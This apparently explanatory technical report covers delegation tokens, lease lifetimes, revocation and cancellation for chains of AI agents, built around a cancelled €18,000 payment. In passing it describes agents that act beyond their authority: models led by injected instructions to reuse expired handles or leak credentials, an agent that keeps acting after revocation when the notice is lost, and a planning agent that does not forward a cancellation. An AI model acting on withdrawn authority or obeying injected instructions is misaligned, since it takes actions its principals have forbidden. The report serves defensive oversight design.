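Many companies already issue tokens through OAuth, using a central authorisation server. RFC 8693, the 2020 standard for OAuth token exchange, lets an agent trade one token for another at that server. The new token can name both the person and the agent acting for that person, with earlier agents nested inside. After Lena's request has passed through all three agents, the record might look like this:

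```
{ "sub": "lena",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" } } } }
```

A service deciding whether to allow the payment must consider only the outermost claims and the current actor, the payment agent. The standard treats the other two agents as "informational only" and doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next.

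RFC 8693 also lets the old token's expiry influence the new one's, but doesn't require the new token to expire by the earlier deadline. A server that gives every new token another 15 minutes therefore complies with the standard and can produce the one-hour chain.

Niyikiza objects that token exchange requires a call to the server at every hop, so delegation stops whenever the server is unavailable. But that call helps with stale instructions, because the server can refuse the next token as soon as Lena cancels.

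*Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another IETF draft, describes the online and offline approaches as two halves of one design. It argues that limits and parent hashes inside a token let an offline verifier reconstruct what a server in the path would already know. This is true of anything fixed at the time of delegation but not of a later cancellation, so the two halves are not equivalent for Lena.

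In another draft, Prasad and colleagues define six ways to carry and validate the list of actors, which differ in how much of the list they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token. Both would improve the record of who took part, but a better record doesn't by itself make anyone's authority expire sooner.

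*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the delegation chain in a web request header and doesn't allow any link to expire later than its parent. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs a receipt containing a time window before any agent acts, and the verifier checks that window against a public log's timestamp instead of the client's clock. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents rather than proposing a new protocol.

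None of these is a finished standard. An Internet-Draft is a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors update it, and several are close to lapsing as of early December 2026.

| Draft | Contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | Narrower tokens derived without a server | Individual draft; version 01 expires 17 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Validated lists of actors | Version 01 expires 17 December 2026 |
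| Nelson | Receipt signed by the user | Informational; version 10 expires 15 December 2026 |
| Hassan | Delegation chain in a request header | Version 00 expires 4 March 2027 |
| *Agent Delegation Chain* | Offline verification of the chain | Published September 2026 |
| McGuinness | Common format for actors | Version 00 expired 1 November 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Guidance on existing standards | Adopted by the IETF's workload identity group, which replaced it with its own draft |

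### Choosing a lifetime

If a company withdraws a grant but has no way to tell the verifier, the token remains usable until it expires. With a lifetime of L, that is up to L if the agent has just renewed the token, and L/2 on average if withdrawals come at random moments. Shorter lifetimes reduce this exposure but require more renewals. When N agents each renew once per lifetime, the server receives N/L requests a second. For 6,000 agents:

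| Token lifetime | Average use after withdrawal | Renewals a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 6.7 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.7 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.07 |

Halving a token's lifetime halves the exposure but doubles the load of issuing tokens. At this scale, that load is a poor reason to choose long lifetimes. AGENTCAP took a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, so a single processor core could issue almost 15,000 a second. Checking whether each order still stands may add much more load than signing the token.

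Availability is a more serious constraint, because agents stop working if they can't renew their tokens in time. If they renew a five-minute token two-thirds of the way through its life, the load rises from 20 to 30 requests a second, but every agent can keep working through a server outage of up to 100 seconds. With one-hour tokens and the same policy, that limit rises to 20 minutes. Agents that start together also renew together, so 6,000 agents restarted at once could all contact the server within the same few seconds. Engineers usually add a random delay to each agent's renewal time to spread these requests out.

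### Leases and heartbeats

A *lease* is authority that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across a network. Leases are useful when communication fails, because authority ends if a renewal gets lost, whereas it stays in place if a revocation message gets lost.

This would help with Lena's cancellation, which reached the planning agent and went no further. Suppose the purchasing agent had a five-minute lease that only the planning agent could renew. If the planning agent stopped renewing it at 09:40, the purchasing agent's authority would end by 09:45 without a message from the planning agent. So would the payment agent's, provided that its token couldn't outlast the purchasing agent's.

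Many systems automate renewal with a *heartbeat*, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A heartbeat is poor evidence that Lena still wants to pay. If a background process renews the lease whenever the planning agent is running, it will keep doing so after 09:40, because the cancellation did not stop the agent. Each renewal should instead depend on whether the order is still open, which the issuer could check by looking up order 4471 in the system where Lena records cancellations.

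The purchasing agent shouldn't be able to renew its own lease just by asking, because a lease that its holder can extend indefinitely has no real expiry, however short each period is.

### Stolen tokens that kept working

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 shows the risk of long-lived authority. Drift is an AI chat product from Salesloft, and companies had used OAuth to connect it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers used the stolen tokens to export data from many of these accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys.

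On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, which had given the attackers access for up to 12 days. A five-minute token that the attackers couldn't renew would have expired before they could do much with it.

Shortening an access token's life makes little difference if a thief can renew access. OAuth applications often hold a *refresh token*, which they exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A refresh token may last for months or until somebody revokes it, and a thief who steals it can renew access just as the real application does.

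Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, warn that long-lived tokens increase the risk of theft through prompt injection, in which hidden instructions manipulate an agent. They would keep credentials in a "wallet", a separate process that signs on the agent's behalf and never places a private key or raw credential in the model's context. This protects the credentials if an attacker manipulates the model into revealing its context. It wouldn't stop someone who broke into the wallet, and a manipulated model could still send the wallet a harmful request to sign, so the token's limits still matter.

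### When the task and the clock disagree

A token expires at a set time, which may not match when the task ends. If the payment agent receives a one-hour token and pays the invoice in two minutes, the token stays usable for another 58 minutes. If the agent has 40 invoices to pay and the token expires after the 23rd, the agent leaves the batch unfinished. A longer lifetime makes unfinished batches less likely, but it also leaves tokens usable for longer after the work is done.

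A language model is also poorly suited to managing its own deadlines, because it has no clock and can infer elapsed time only from the text it receives. If the surrounding program adds no timestamps, a reply that arrives after three seconds looks the same to the model as one that arrives after three hours.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models consider elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again. Each test conversation ended with a question that the model could answer by using an earlier result or calling a tool for a new one. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above about 65% for agreement with people's preferences, and guessing would score about 50%. Those models are now more than a year old, and deciding whether to refresh information is different from obeying an expiry time. But the result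 is a good reason to have the verifier check expiry against its own clock instead of relying on the model to remember when its authority ends.

Companies can reduce the mismatch by granting each kind of authority only when the task reaches the stage that needs it. In Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday-planning example, a coordinating agent first issues tokens that let other agents hold seats and rooms. After the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator revokes those tokens and issues new ones for spending money. Lena's purchasing agent could likewise start with authority only to watch for the delivery, then receive authority at 09:55 to request payment.

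*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents by ending each temporary permission when its subtask is complete. Its system, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools. In one example, an agent must add a timeout setting to one file and then carry it through to a second. At first it can use only the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks the request against a contract written before the task began, then issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the options shown to the model and refuses any later attempt to use it.

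PORTICO opens or closes a grant only in response to events from trusted sources, such as a test it ran itself, a change of stage in the workflow software or an instruction from an authenticated person. The model can't do this just by announcing that a subtask has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs without going outside the contract. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten. In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle properly and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, which included writing files, altering version-control data and contacting outside servers, while the comparison system allowed them all.

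The two systems differed only in whether they withdrew permissions, so the clear difference in their results was predictable. It confirms that the mechanism works, but not how often agents would reuse old authority without being led to do so. There is also little evidence that hiding expired options makes models behave better. In one set of tests, PORTICO had to block 67 forbidden proposals, compared with 84 when the model could see a broader set of options under the same rules. In a smaller set, PORTICO had to block more, with 48 compared with 39 under the broader display.

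Agents completed fewer tasks under PORTICO. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of task and model on real software projects, they completed 31, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts closed permissions too early or provided no trusted way to reopen them, and some models didn't ask for access again. Santos-Grueiro argues that people can at least see an incomplete task, but not leftover authority. That trade-off is reasonable for an €18,000 payment, which a person can approve again the same afternoon, but less so for a task that does damage if it stops halfway.

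Under such a contract, confirmation of the delivery could start the payment agent's authority, and either a completed payment or Lena's cancellation could end it. The authority would still need an expiry time, because otherwise it would last indefinitely if neither of those events arrived. Her cancellation at 09:40 would also have to go directly to the monitor, since the planning agent did not pass it on.

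## Revoking authority along a delegation chain

Revocation helps Lena only if it reaches the payment agent's verifier before the payment is made. *Provable Authority* (2026) notes that the verifier needs a live status check or a sufficiently recent signed record to rule out a revocation.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes every token as a cached copy of a permission. Processor designers have long had a similar problem with copies of data. When one core changes a value, the hardware has to update or discard the copies held by the other cores.

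### Five ways to learn of a revocation

According to *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019), most traditional ways of revoking web certificates suffer from delay, poor availability or loss of privacy. Agent systems face the same trade-offs.

With a **published list**, the issuer regularly publishes a signed list of revoked tokens. Each verifier downloads the list and looks up tokens locally, so the issuer doesn't learn which tokens are in use. But if the issuer publishes and the verifier downloads every ten minutes, a revocation can take almost 20 minutes to take effect. The list also needs its own expiry time, because a verifier that can't download a new list during an outage could otherwise keep treating its last one as valid.

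Checking for revocations more often shortens the delay before they take effect. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a gateway that polled a revocation service every five seconds and kept each answer for five seconds. After a revocation, the gateway took an average of 2.6 seconds to begin refusing all requests, about half the polling interval, and 5.2 seconds at worst.

With a **live status query**, the verifier asks the issuer about a token just before accepting it. The answer is almost current, but every action needs an extra exchange of messages. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer of web certificates, ran such a service using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, reports that it handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt closed the service in August 2025 and now relies on published lists, mainly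 because the queries revealed to it which websites people were visiting, according to Aas. Industry rules had already made live queries optional and lists mandatory from March 2024, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*.

These objections are much weaker for Lena's company. It already knows which invoices it pays, and even 200 payment requests a second would be a tiny fraction of the load on Let's Encrypt. Subramanian and Sengupta likewise consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases.

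With **pushed notices**, the issuer notifies verifiers of each revocation as soon as it happens. Notices can arrive within seconds, and the method needs few messages when revocations are rare. However, the issuer must know every verifier that might accept the token, and a verifier that receives no notice can't tell whether nothing was revoked or the notice was lost. Sending numbered messages regularly, even when there is nothing to revoke, would at least let the verifier detect a missing one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends a standard for pushed notices called the Shared Signals Framework, but also calls revocation "largely unsolved" in systems where agents delegate tokens offline.

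**Refusal to renew** requires no notice, because the issuer lets a short-lived token expire without replacing it. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025), which concerns companies that serve websites on behalf of their owners, points out that verifiers then need no separate status check. As with a lease, revocation can take as long as the token's remaining life, and an outage that prevents renewal also ends authority that nobody has revoked.

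A **cryptographic accumulator** condenses the whole set of valid tokens into one number. In a toy example, the issuer assigns the primes 3, 5 and 7 to three tokens and publishes

A = g^(3 × 5 × 7) mod N

where g is a public number and N is the product of two large secret primes. The holder of token 5 also receives a *witness*, w = g^(3 × 7) mod N. The verifier accepts the token if w⁵ mod N equals A. To revoke token 3, the issuer publishes A′ = g^(5 × 7) mod N. The holder of token 3 would now need a cube root of A′, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently without the factors of N.

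The verifier stores one number however many tokens there are, and it doesn't have to query the issuer about each one. But the change to A′ also invalidates the witness for token 5, whose holder must replace it with g⁷ mod N. An agent that misses this update can't use authority it still has. A verifier that still has the old value will keep accepting token 3, so an accumulator still has the delay of a published list. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest numbering each published value, and warn that the cryptography is complex to manage.

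### When the verifier gets no answer

If a status query gets no answer, the verifier must either allow the payment or refuse it (*fail closed*). If it allows the payment, anyone who can block the query can make a revoked token work again. But if it fails closed, an outage of the status service stops every payment, including those nobody has cancelled. For Lena's invoice, failing closed is the better choice, because the supplier can probably wait an hour and the company may never recover a mistaken €18,000.

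A verifier can also rely on a recent revocation status for a limited time and then refuse requests. When the researchers cut the gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* off from its revocation service, it refused every request after its five-second cache expired. *Provable Authority* sets a separate maximum age for each piece of evidence, depending partly on the risk of the transaction. Under such a rule, a company could accept an hour-old status for reading an invoice but require one no more than ten seconds old for paying it.

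The verifier has to measure that age from the time the status was originally observed. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents run by different organisations, passes status information through several caches, so it recommends that each result include its source and the time of observation. Suppose a cache fetches the status of Lena's order at 09:36 and the verifier copies it at 09:44. If the verifier counts five minutes from its own download, it will still accept the order at 09:48, using information from before the cancellation.

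Parakhin's simulation compares how many unauthorised operations an agent can perform before a revocation takes effect under different methods. The agent performed 100 operations per unit of time, and messages took five units to arrive. Pushed notices allowed 500 unauthorised operations, a form of checking on use allowed 2,400, a 60-unit token lifetime allowed 6,000 and a token limited to 50 uses allowed 50. All ten runs of each method gave the same total because the totals follow directly from the settings (for pushed notices, 100 × 5 = 500).

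The limit on uses still helps, because a faster agent can't exceed it. But it applies to each capability separately, so three agents with their own 50-use tokens could perform 150 operations between them. It also wouldn't protect Lena, because a single operation is enough to cause her loss.

### How delay grows down the chain

Suppose each agent learns of a withdrawal only by checking the agent directly above it every d minutes. A withdrawal can then take up to n × d minutes to pass down n links, and takes n × d/2 minutes on average if the agents check at unrelated times.

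Lena's cancellation goes from her order system to the planning agent, then to the purchasing agent, then to the payment agent's verifier. With checks every five minutes at each link, crossing these three links takes 7.5 minutes on average and up to 15. A cancellation at 09:40 might not arrive until 09:55, just as the delivery comes in. In a chain with ten links, the worst case is 50 minutes.

These figures assume that every agent passes a cancellation on. If each link works 99% of the time, a cancellation gets through three links about 97% of the time and ten links about 90%. Lena's planning agent never passes on her cancellation, so more frequent checks between the other agents would not help.

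The verifier can avoid this by asking the root, Lena's order system, whether order 4471 is still open. With the same checking interval, the delay is then at most five minutes, however many agents are in the chain. Every token must preserve the order's identifier and the order system's address. The verifier must also be able to reach that system, which may be difficult if the payment agent belongs to another company.

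Checking only with the root can miss authority withdrawn further down the chain. If the purchasing agent's operator stops trusting the payment agent, a root check will still show Lena's order as open. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a design in which the service follows each token to its parent and checks every token in the chain. If each query takes 50 milliseconds, checking ten tokens takes half a second. A token that lists its whole ancestry would let the service send all the queries at once, but it would still need every answer. If each status server is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all ten are available only about 99% of the time.

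A shared registry reduces this to a single check. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes one for agents that modify and replace themselves. When somebody revokes an agent's authority, the registry records a "cut". A broker checks an agent's complete ancestry against these cuts before each protected action. If the purchasing agent is offline when Lena cancels, the broker will still refuse its next request. During a network failure, the design withholds permission until current information is available.

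### Whom a revocation should reach

Lena wants to stop her own order without stopping everybody else's. In 2001 Hagström and colleagues published a classification of revocations that makes such wishes precise. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, explain its three choices:

- **Propagation.** A local revocation affects only the direct recipient. A global one also affects everyone to whom the recipient passed the authority.
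- **Dominance.** A weak revocation leaves permissions that the recipient got from other people. A strong one also removes those permissions if the people who granted them depend on the revoker for their own authority.
- **Resilience.** A deletion removes a permission, but somebody else may grant it again. A negative revocation records a prohibition that overrides new grants until somebody lifts it.

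Three choices with two options each give eight schemes, and the right one depends on the reason for revoking. In an example from Cramer et al., an employee moves to another job. The permissions the employee gave to colleagues should normally survive, but if the employee had abused those permissions, the colleagues should lose them too.

Lena's cancellation should be global, because the purchasing and payment agents are acting on her order. It should be weak, so that they can continue to work for other managers. It should also be negative, but only for invoice 4471. Without a negative revocation, the planning agent could ignore the cancellation and issue a new token for the same invoice at 09:50.

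Negative revocations are hard to combine safely. Cramer and colleagues found that the definition Hagström and colleagues used could grant access even when every chain to the recipient included someone who had prohibited it. A safer definition fixes this, but it makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large network of delegations. The problem becomes manageable if chains are short or the delegations form a tree. A limit on further delegation, like the one in AGENTCAP, therefore also helps with revocation.

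### Shared agents and VERA

In practice, delegations often don't form a tree. Let A be Lena's planning agent and B a colleague's planning agent. Both delegate to the same purchasing agent, C, which delegates to the payment agent, D:

```
Lena      → A → C → D
Colleague → B → C
```

If Lena withdraws the delegation from A to C, a system that cascades revocation down the chain will cut off C and everything below it. This also stops the colleague's work, although nobody has cancelled it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that a cascade may still fail to stop a message or prepared payment that an agent has already handed on.

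Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path connects it to a root, meaning a source of authority that verifiers already trust. Removing delegation e from the network G should therefore end authority for exactly these agents:

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a root, and ∖ means "except for". The formula gives the set of agents that could reach a root only through e. When Lena withdraws A → C, the formula gives an empty set, because C and D still have a path through B. If C had no delegation from B, C and D would both lose their authority.

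When several withdrawals arrive together, a program has to remove all the withdrawn delegations before working out who is still connected. Suppose Lena and her colleague both cancel. Removing only A → C or only B → C disconnects nobody, so a program that calculates each removal separately and combines the results will revoke nothing. In tests on 200 random networks, calculating removals separately missed at least one agent in an average of 21% of batches.

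Under VERA's rule, C could still pay the invoice that Lena cancelled if the permissions are too broad. For example, if both managers have delegated "pay approved suppliers", C can use the colleague's authority to pay it. But VERA traces paths for a particular permission, which can specify a resource as well as an action. If Lena's delegation covers only invoice 4471 and her colleague's covers only invoice 4502, C can't use the path through B to pay the cancelled invoice.

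A verifier can check the result without seeing the whole network, using a proof that shows an intact path for each agent that keeps its authority. For each agent that loses authority, the proof contains a signed list of every delegation the agent had accepted, so nobody can hide a surviving one. Checking a proof took about 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 for 2,000. The verifier checks the proof when a revocation arrives, not before every tool call.

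To test the rule, Liu and colleagues recorded workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework for agents, and replayed their delegations. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and all 500 resulting proofs passed verification. In 320 cases they withdrew a delegation from a shared agent that had another valid source of authority. In all of these cases, VERA kept the agent authorized, while a cascade cut it off.

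They also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals under several rules. VERA selected the right agents in every case, while a cascade did so in 35.7%. A cascade limited to one organisation's agents was right in 49.0% of cases and failed in all 880 where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation.

VERA's perfect score was inevitable, because its own rule defined the right answer. If a company requires approval from two managers, the authority should end if either withdraws approval, but VERA's rule would wrongly preserve it. The 20 repetitions add little information about workflows, so the evidence about their structure comes from 25 cases the researchers chose. Thirteen of these contained a shared agent, but that doesn't establish how common shared agents are in real companies. In the replayed networks, the verifier already had each revocation, so these tests can't show how long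 a revocation would take to arrive or what agents would do in the meantime.

### Genuine and forged cancellations

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, went to the Philippine island of Lubang late in the Second World War. His orders were to surrender under no circumstances (Langbart, *Onoda of the Jungle*, 2023). When he found leaflets announcing that the war was over, he took them for an American trick (NPR, *Japanese Soldier Who Fought On For 29 Years After WWII Dies*, 2014). He kept fighting until March 1974, when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty. By then, about 30 islanders had died in the fighting.

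The leaflets were accurate, but Onoda could not authenticate them. A verifier that ignores unsigned cancellations can likewise reject a genuine one. Onoda's rule also depended on one man being alive and willing to travel. Similarly, if a company's only cancellation key belongs to Lena and she loses it, the company can't cancel her orders, so it should name a second person who can.

Accepting every cancellation would be dangerous too. A competitor could email the purchasing agent "Lena has cancelled", and the supplier would go unpaid. An attacker could stop all of a company's payments like this without stealing any money or breaking any key. An agent can reasonably pause and ask Lena about such a message, but the verifier should withdraw authority only after checking that the revocation comes from somebody entitled to make it.

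Cancellations can also be replayed. If Lena cancels an order at 09:40 and reinstates it at 11:00, someone could resend the 09:40 message and cancel the order again. *OpenAgenet* recommends that each change of status come from an authorised party and include the credential's identifier, the old and new status, the reason, a sequence number and the time. The verifier can then reject the resent cancellation because it has already accepted a message with a higher sequence number.

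An attacker who can't forge a revocation might instead supply an old list that omits a real one. VERA's log guards against this with signed checkpoints that contain the log's entry count and a hash of its history. A verifier that has received 42 entries will reject a log with only 41, but one that never received entry 42 can't detect that it is missing. The log therefore also needs an age limit.

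In the LangGraph tests, VERA rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 proofs that left out a delegation. Zhu and Wang's prototype compares declared identities with a fixed list and doesn't require callers to prove that they hold a key, so it doesn't provide comparable evidence.

### When a revocation is complete

Even a genuine revocation that has arrived may not have taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied systems in which several tool gateways, each doing a job like that of AGENTCAP's gateway, keep local copies of agents' authority. They divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

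| Stage | What has happened | Needed for completion? |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed notice for delivery | Progress only |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | Progress only |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | Progress only |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing and returned a receipt | Yes |
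| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period | Yes |

Evidence from the first four stages can't show whether the revocation took effect at every gateway, because two runs can be identical up to C3 and then diverge. In one, the receiver passes the notice to every gateway. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails and that gateway allows another payment.

The researchers created this failure on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, but its gateways allowed 112 of the 225 test calls, and all 112 changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on a separately built set of machines. With the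 connection working, no calls got through.

The researchers expected 112 calls to get through because they had assigned that many to the blocked gateways beforehand. The 49.78% proportion therefore isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail.

In a further experiment, the researchers used an agent that could react to each result and revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the revocation notice was delivered correctly, the gateways denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When one receiver failed to pass the notice on, the agent made 344 more calls and caused 145 changes. The experiment confirms that a live agent can keep acting after its authority is revoked if the notice isn't passed on. However, the agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, and succeeded at only 4 of 60 task runs. A more capable agent might behave very differently after a refusal.

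Letting receivers poll for notices as well as receive pushed ones doesn't necessarily repair the fault. Keycloak supports both, but it stops treating a pushed notice as pending once the receiver acknowledges it. A sender could instead keep each revocation open until the gateways' receipts arrive, and send it again if any are missing.

Repairing missed notices takes extra messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways while an operator suppressed some of the notices. At 20% suppression, pushed notices with a separate repair path allowed about 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for polling a log. At 50% suppression, the repair design allowed only 1.7 outdated calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, compared with six for polling. That exceeded the researchers' limit of 8.1.

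Under this standard, Lena's company should mark her cancellation as complete only after it has received a receipt from the payment gateway and then checked the bank's own records for a payment to the supplier during the set period. An acknowledgement from the payment agent's server isn't enough. The company must also know which gateways can pay. If it forgets the subsidiary's gateway, it won't notice that a receipt from there is missing.

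## Work that continues after authority is withdrawn

Suppose the delivery comes early. At 09:35 the payment agent submits the €18,000 payment, every check passes, and the company's payment service queues it for the 10:00 batch. Lena cancels at 09:40, and this time her cancellation gets through. The company revokes the payment agent's token, the agent's server acknowledges the cancellation, and the agent's process exits. At 10:00 a worker program takes the payment from the queue and sends it to the bank.

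*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a similar case, in which a controller sees all three signals while a message waits in another service's queue. Each signal is accurate, but none of them concerns the queue:

| Signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer treats this token as valid | Payments accepted earlier, tokens derived from this one, and verifiers using a stored answer |
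| Process exited | One program has stopped running | Work it had already passed to queues, schedulers or other agents |
| Cancellation acknowledged | A server has received the request to stop | Whether the work, or anything started by it, will stop |

The payment service checked the token at 09:35, and the worker doesn't check it again. The gateway receipts that Liu and colleagues require wouldn't help either, because refusing new requests doesn't stop one the gateway has already let through. Checking the bank's records would reveal the payment only after the money had gone.

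### What cancellation means in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent's software, the client, call tools on a server. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), a client cancels an ordinary request by sending a notice or, over the web, closing the connection. The server should then stop working on the request, but it may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

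A client may never be able to tell whether a request it cancelled was completed. A server should not answer a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any answer that arrives anyway. If a payment tool finishes just before the cancellation reaches it, the client may therefore discard the reply confirming the payment.

A lost connection also counts as a cancellation, even if nobody meant to cancel. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to then resend the request under a new identifier. If the server had already paid, the second request would look like a new payment. A payment tool therefore needs an identifier that stays the same across attempts, such as the invoice number.

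Longer jobs follow separate rules, under which the server returns a task number that the client uses to check progress. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed". The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it has asked to cancel. That is harmless for a weather lookup, but a client that has tried to stop a payment should keep checking the task until it reaches a final status.

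A2A is no stricter. According to the reading of the specification in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, an A2A server attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee that all the work under it has stopped. Google Cloud's reference page for cancelling A2A tasks on its platform, *Method*, says to expect "no more task updates" if the agent supports cancellation, but it doesn't mention the task's effects. Lena couldn't tell from the lack of updates whether the payment had stopped.

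Neither protocol could reasonably guarantee more, since a server can't stop a payment that the bank has already accepted. But an agent that receives an acknowledgement might tell Lena that the payment has been stopped when it hasn't.

### Stop controls in six frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model's tool calls and provides controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

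The main tests used no language model, because the controls belong to the framework and a model would only have added randomness. Khan wrote the smallest possible workflow for each control, with ordinary functions in place of the agent's decisions. Each function wrote to a log when a real tool would have sent the email or taken the money. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then compared the log with the time of the pause, cancellation or timeout.

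| Failure | Where it occurred | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel action goes ahead during an approval pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | CrewAI asks for review only after a tool has run, so the test doesn't apply |
| An action repeats when the agent resumes | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An action takes effect after cancellation | All six | Interruptible Python tools in LangGraph, Microsoft and OpenAI |
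| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI; CrewAI reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect |

Khan considers the approval failure the most serious. Suppose the payment agent asks Lena to approve a payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework waits for Lena's approval before paying but sends the email immediately, so the supplier will already have it even if she refuses.

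Which actions a pause stops depends on where the developer puts it. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause still ran. LangGraph held back all 363 actions that depended on the approval, along with 331 parallel actions due in later steps. A developer who makes the payment depend on the approval therefore gets the expected protection. The failure affects developers who assume that a pause also stops other actions in the same step.

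After an approval, both versions of LangGraph run the interrupted step again from its beginning, which repeats anything the step did before the pause. The three frameworks without this fault save the completed work and continue from there.

Whether a tool keeps acting after a cancellation depends on how it runs. In Python, a framework can interrupt a tool that regularly hands control back to it. Many tools instead run on a separate thread, which keeps running after the framework has reported the cancellation. The person who clicks "cancel" has no way to know which kind of tool is running.

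Using a workflow engine designed to survive crashes solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step. It didn't repeat completed actions, but parallel actions still went ahead during a pause. Temporal delivers cancellations through heartbeats, the periodic signals a tool sends to show that it is still running. A tool that sent no heartbeats therefore finished its work after the cancellation, but the same tool stopped when it sent them.

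### How often real models trigger the fault

Khan then put live models in charge of a LangGraph workflow, using three tasks that tend to trigger the approval failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs (300 per model), an action took effect while the workflow was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's chat model for none.

The workflow had the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. Whenever a model proposed that action together with another tool call, LangGraph ran the action during the pause, as the earlier tests predicted. The live runs therefore add mainly a measure of how often models propose such combinations. Because the tasks were selected to encourage them, the overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use.

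Ordinary benchmark tasks rarely produced the combination. Khan examined 431 turns in which two models used tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 71 of these turns, a model proposed an action that would have needed approval, but never alongside a harmless lookup. GPT-4o proposed two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. The models usually looked up information in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

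The frameworks don't enforce that habit, so it is not a safeguard. On five tasks that called for two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs. The instruction "Pay the supplier and let them know" has the same form. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones might behave differently.

Outside the laboratory, Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after someone cancelled it. None of the reports described a parallel action taking effect during an approval pause, but a user might never notice that the action came before the refusal.

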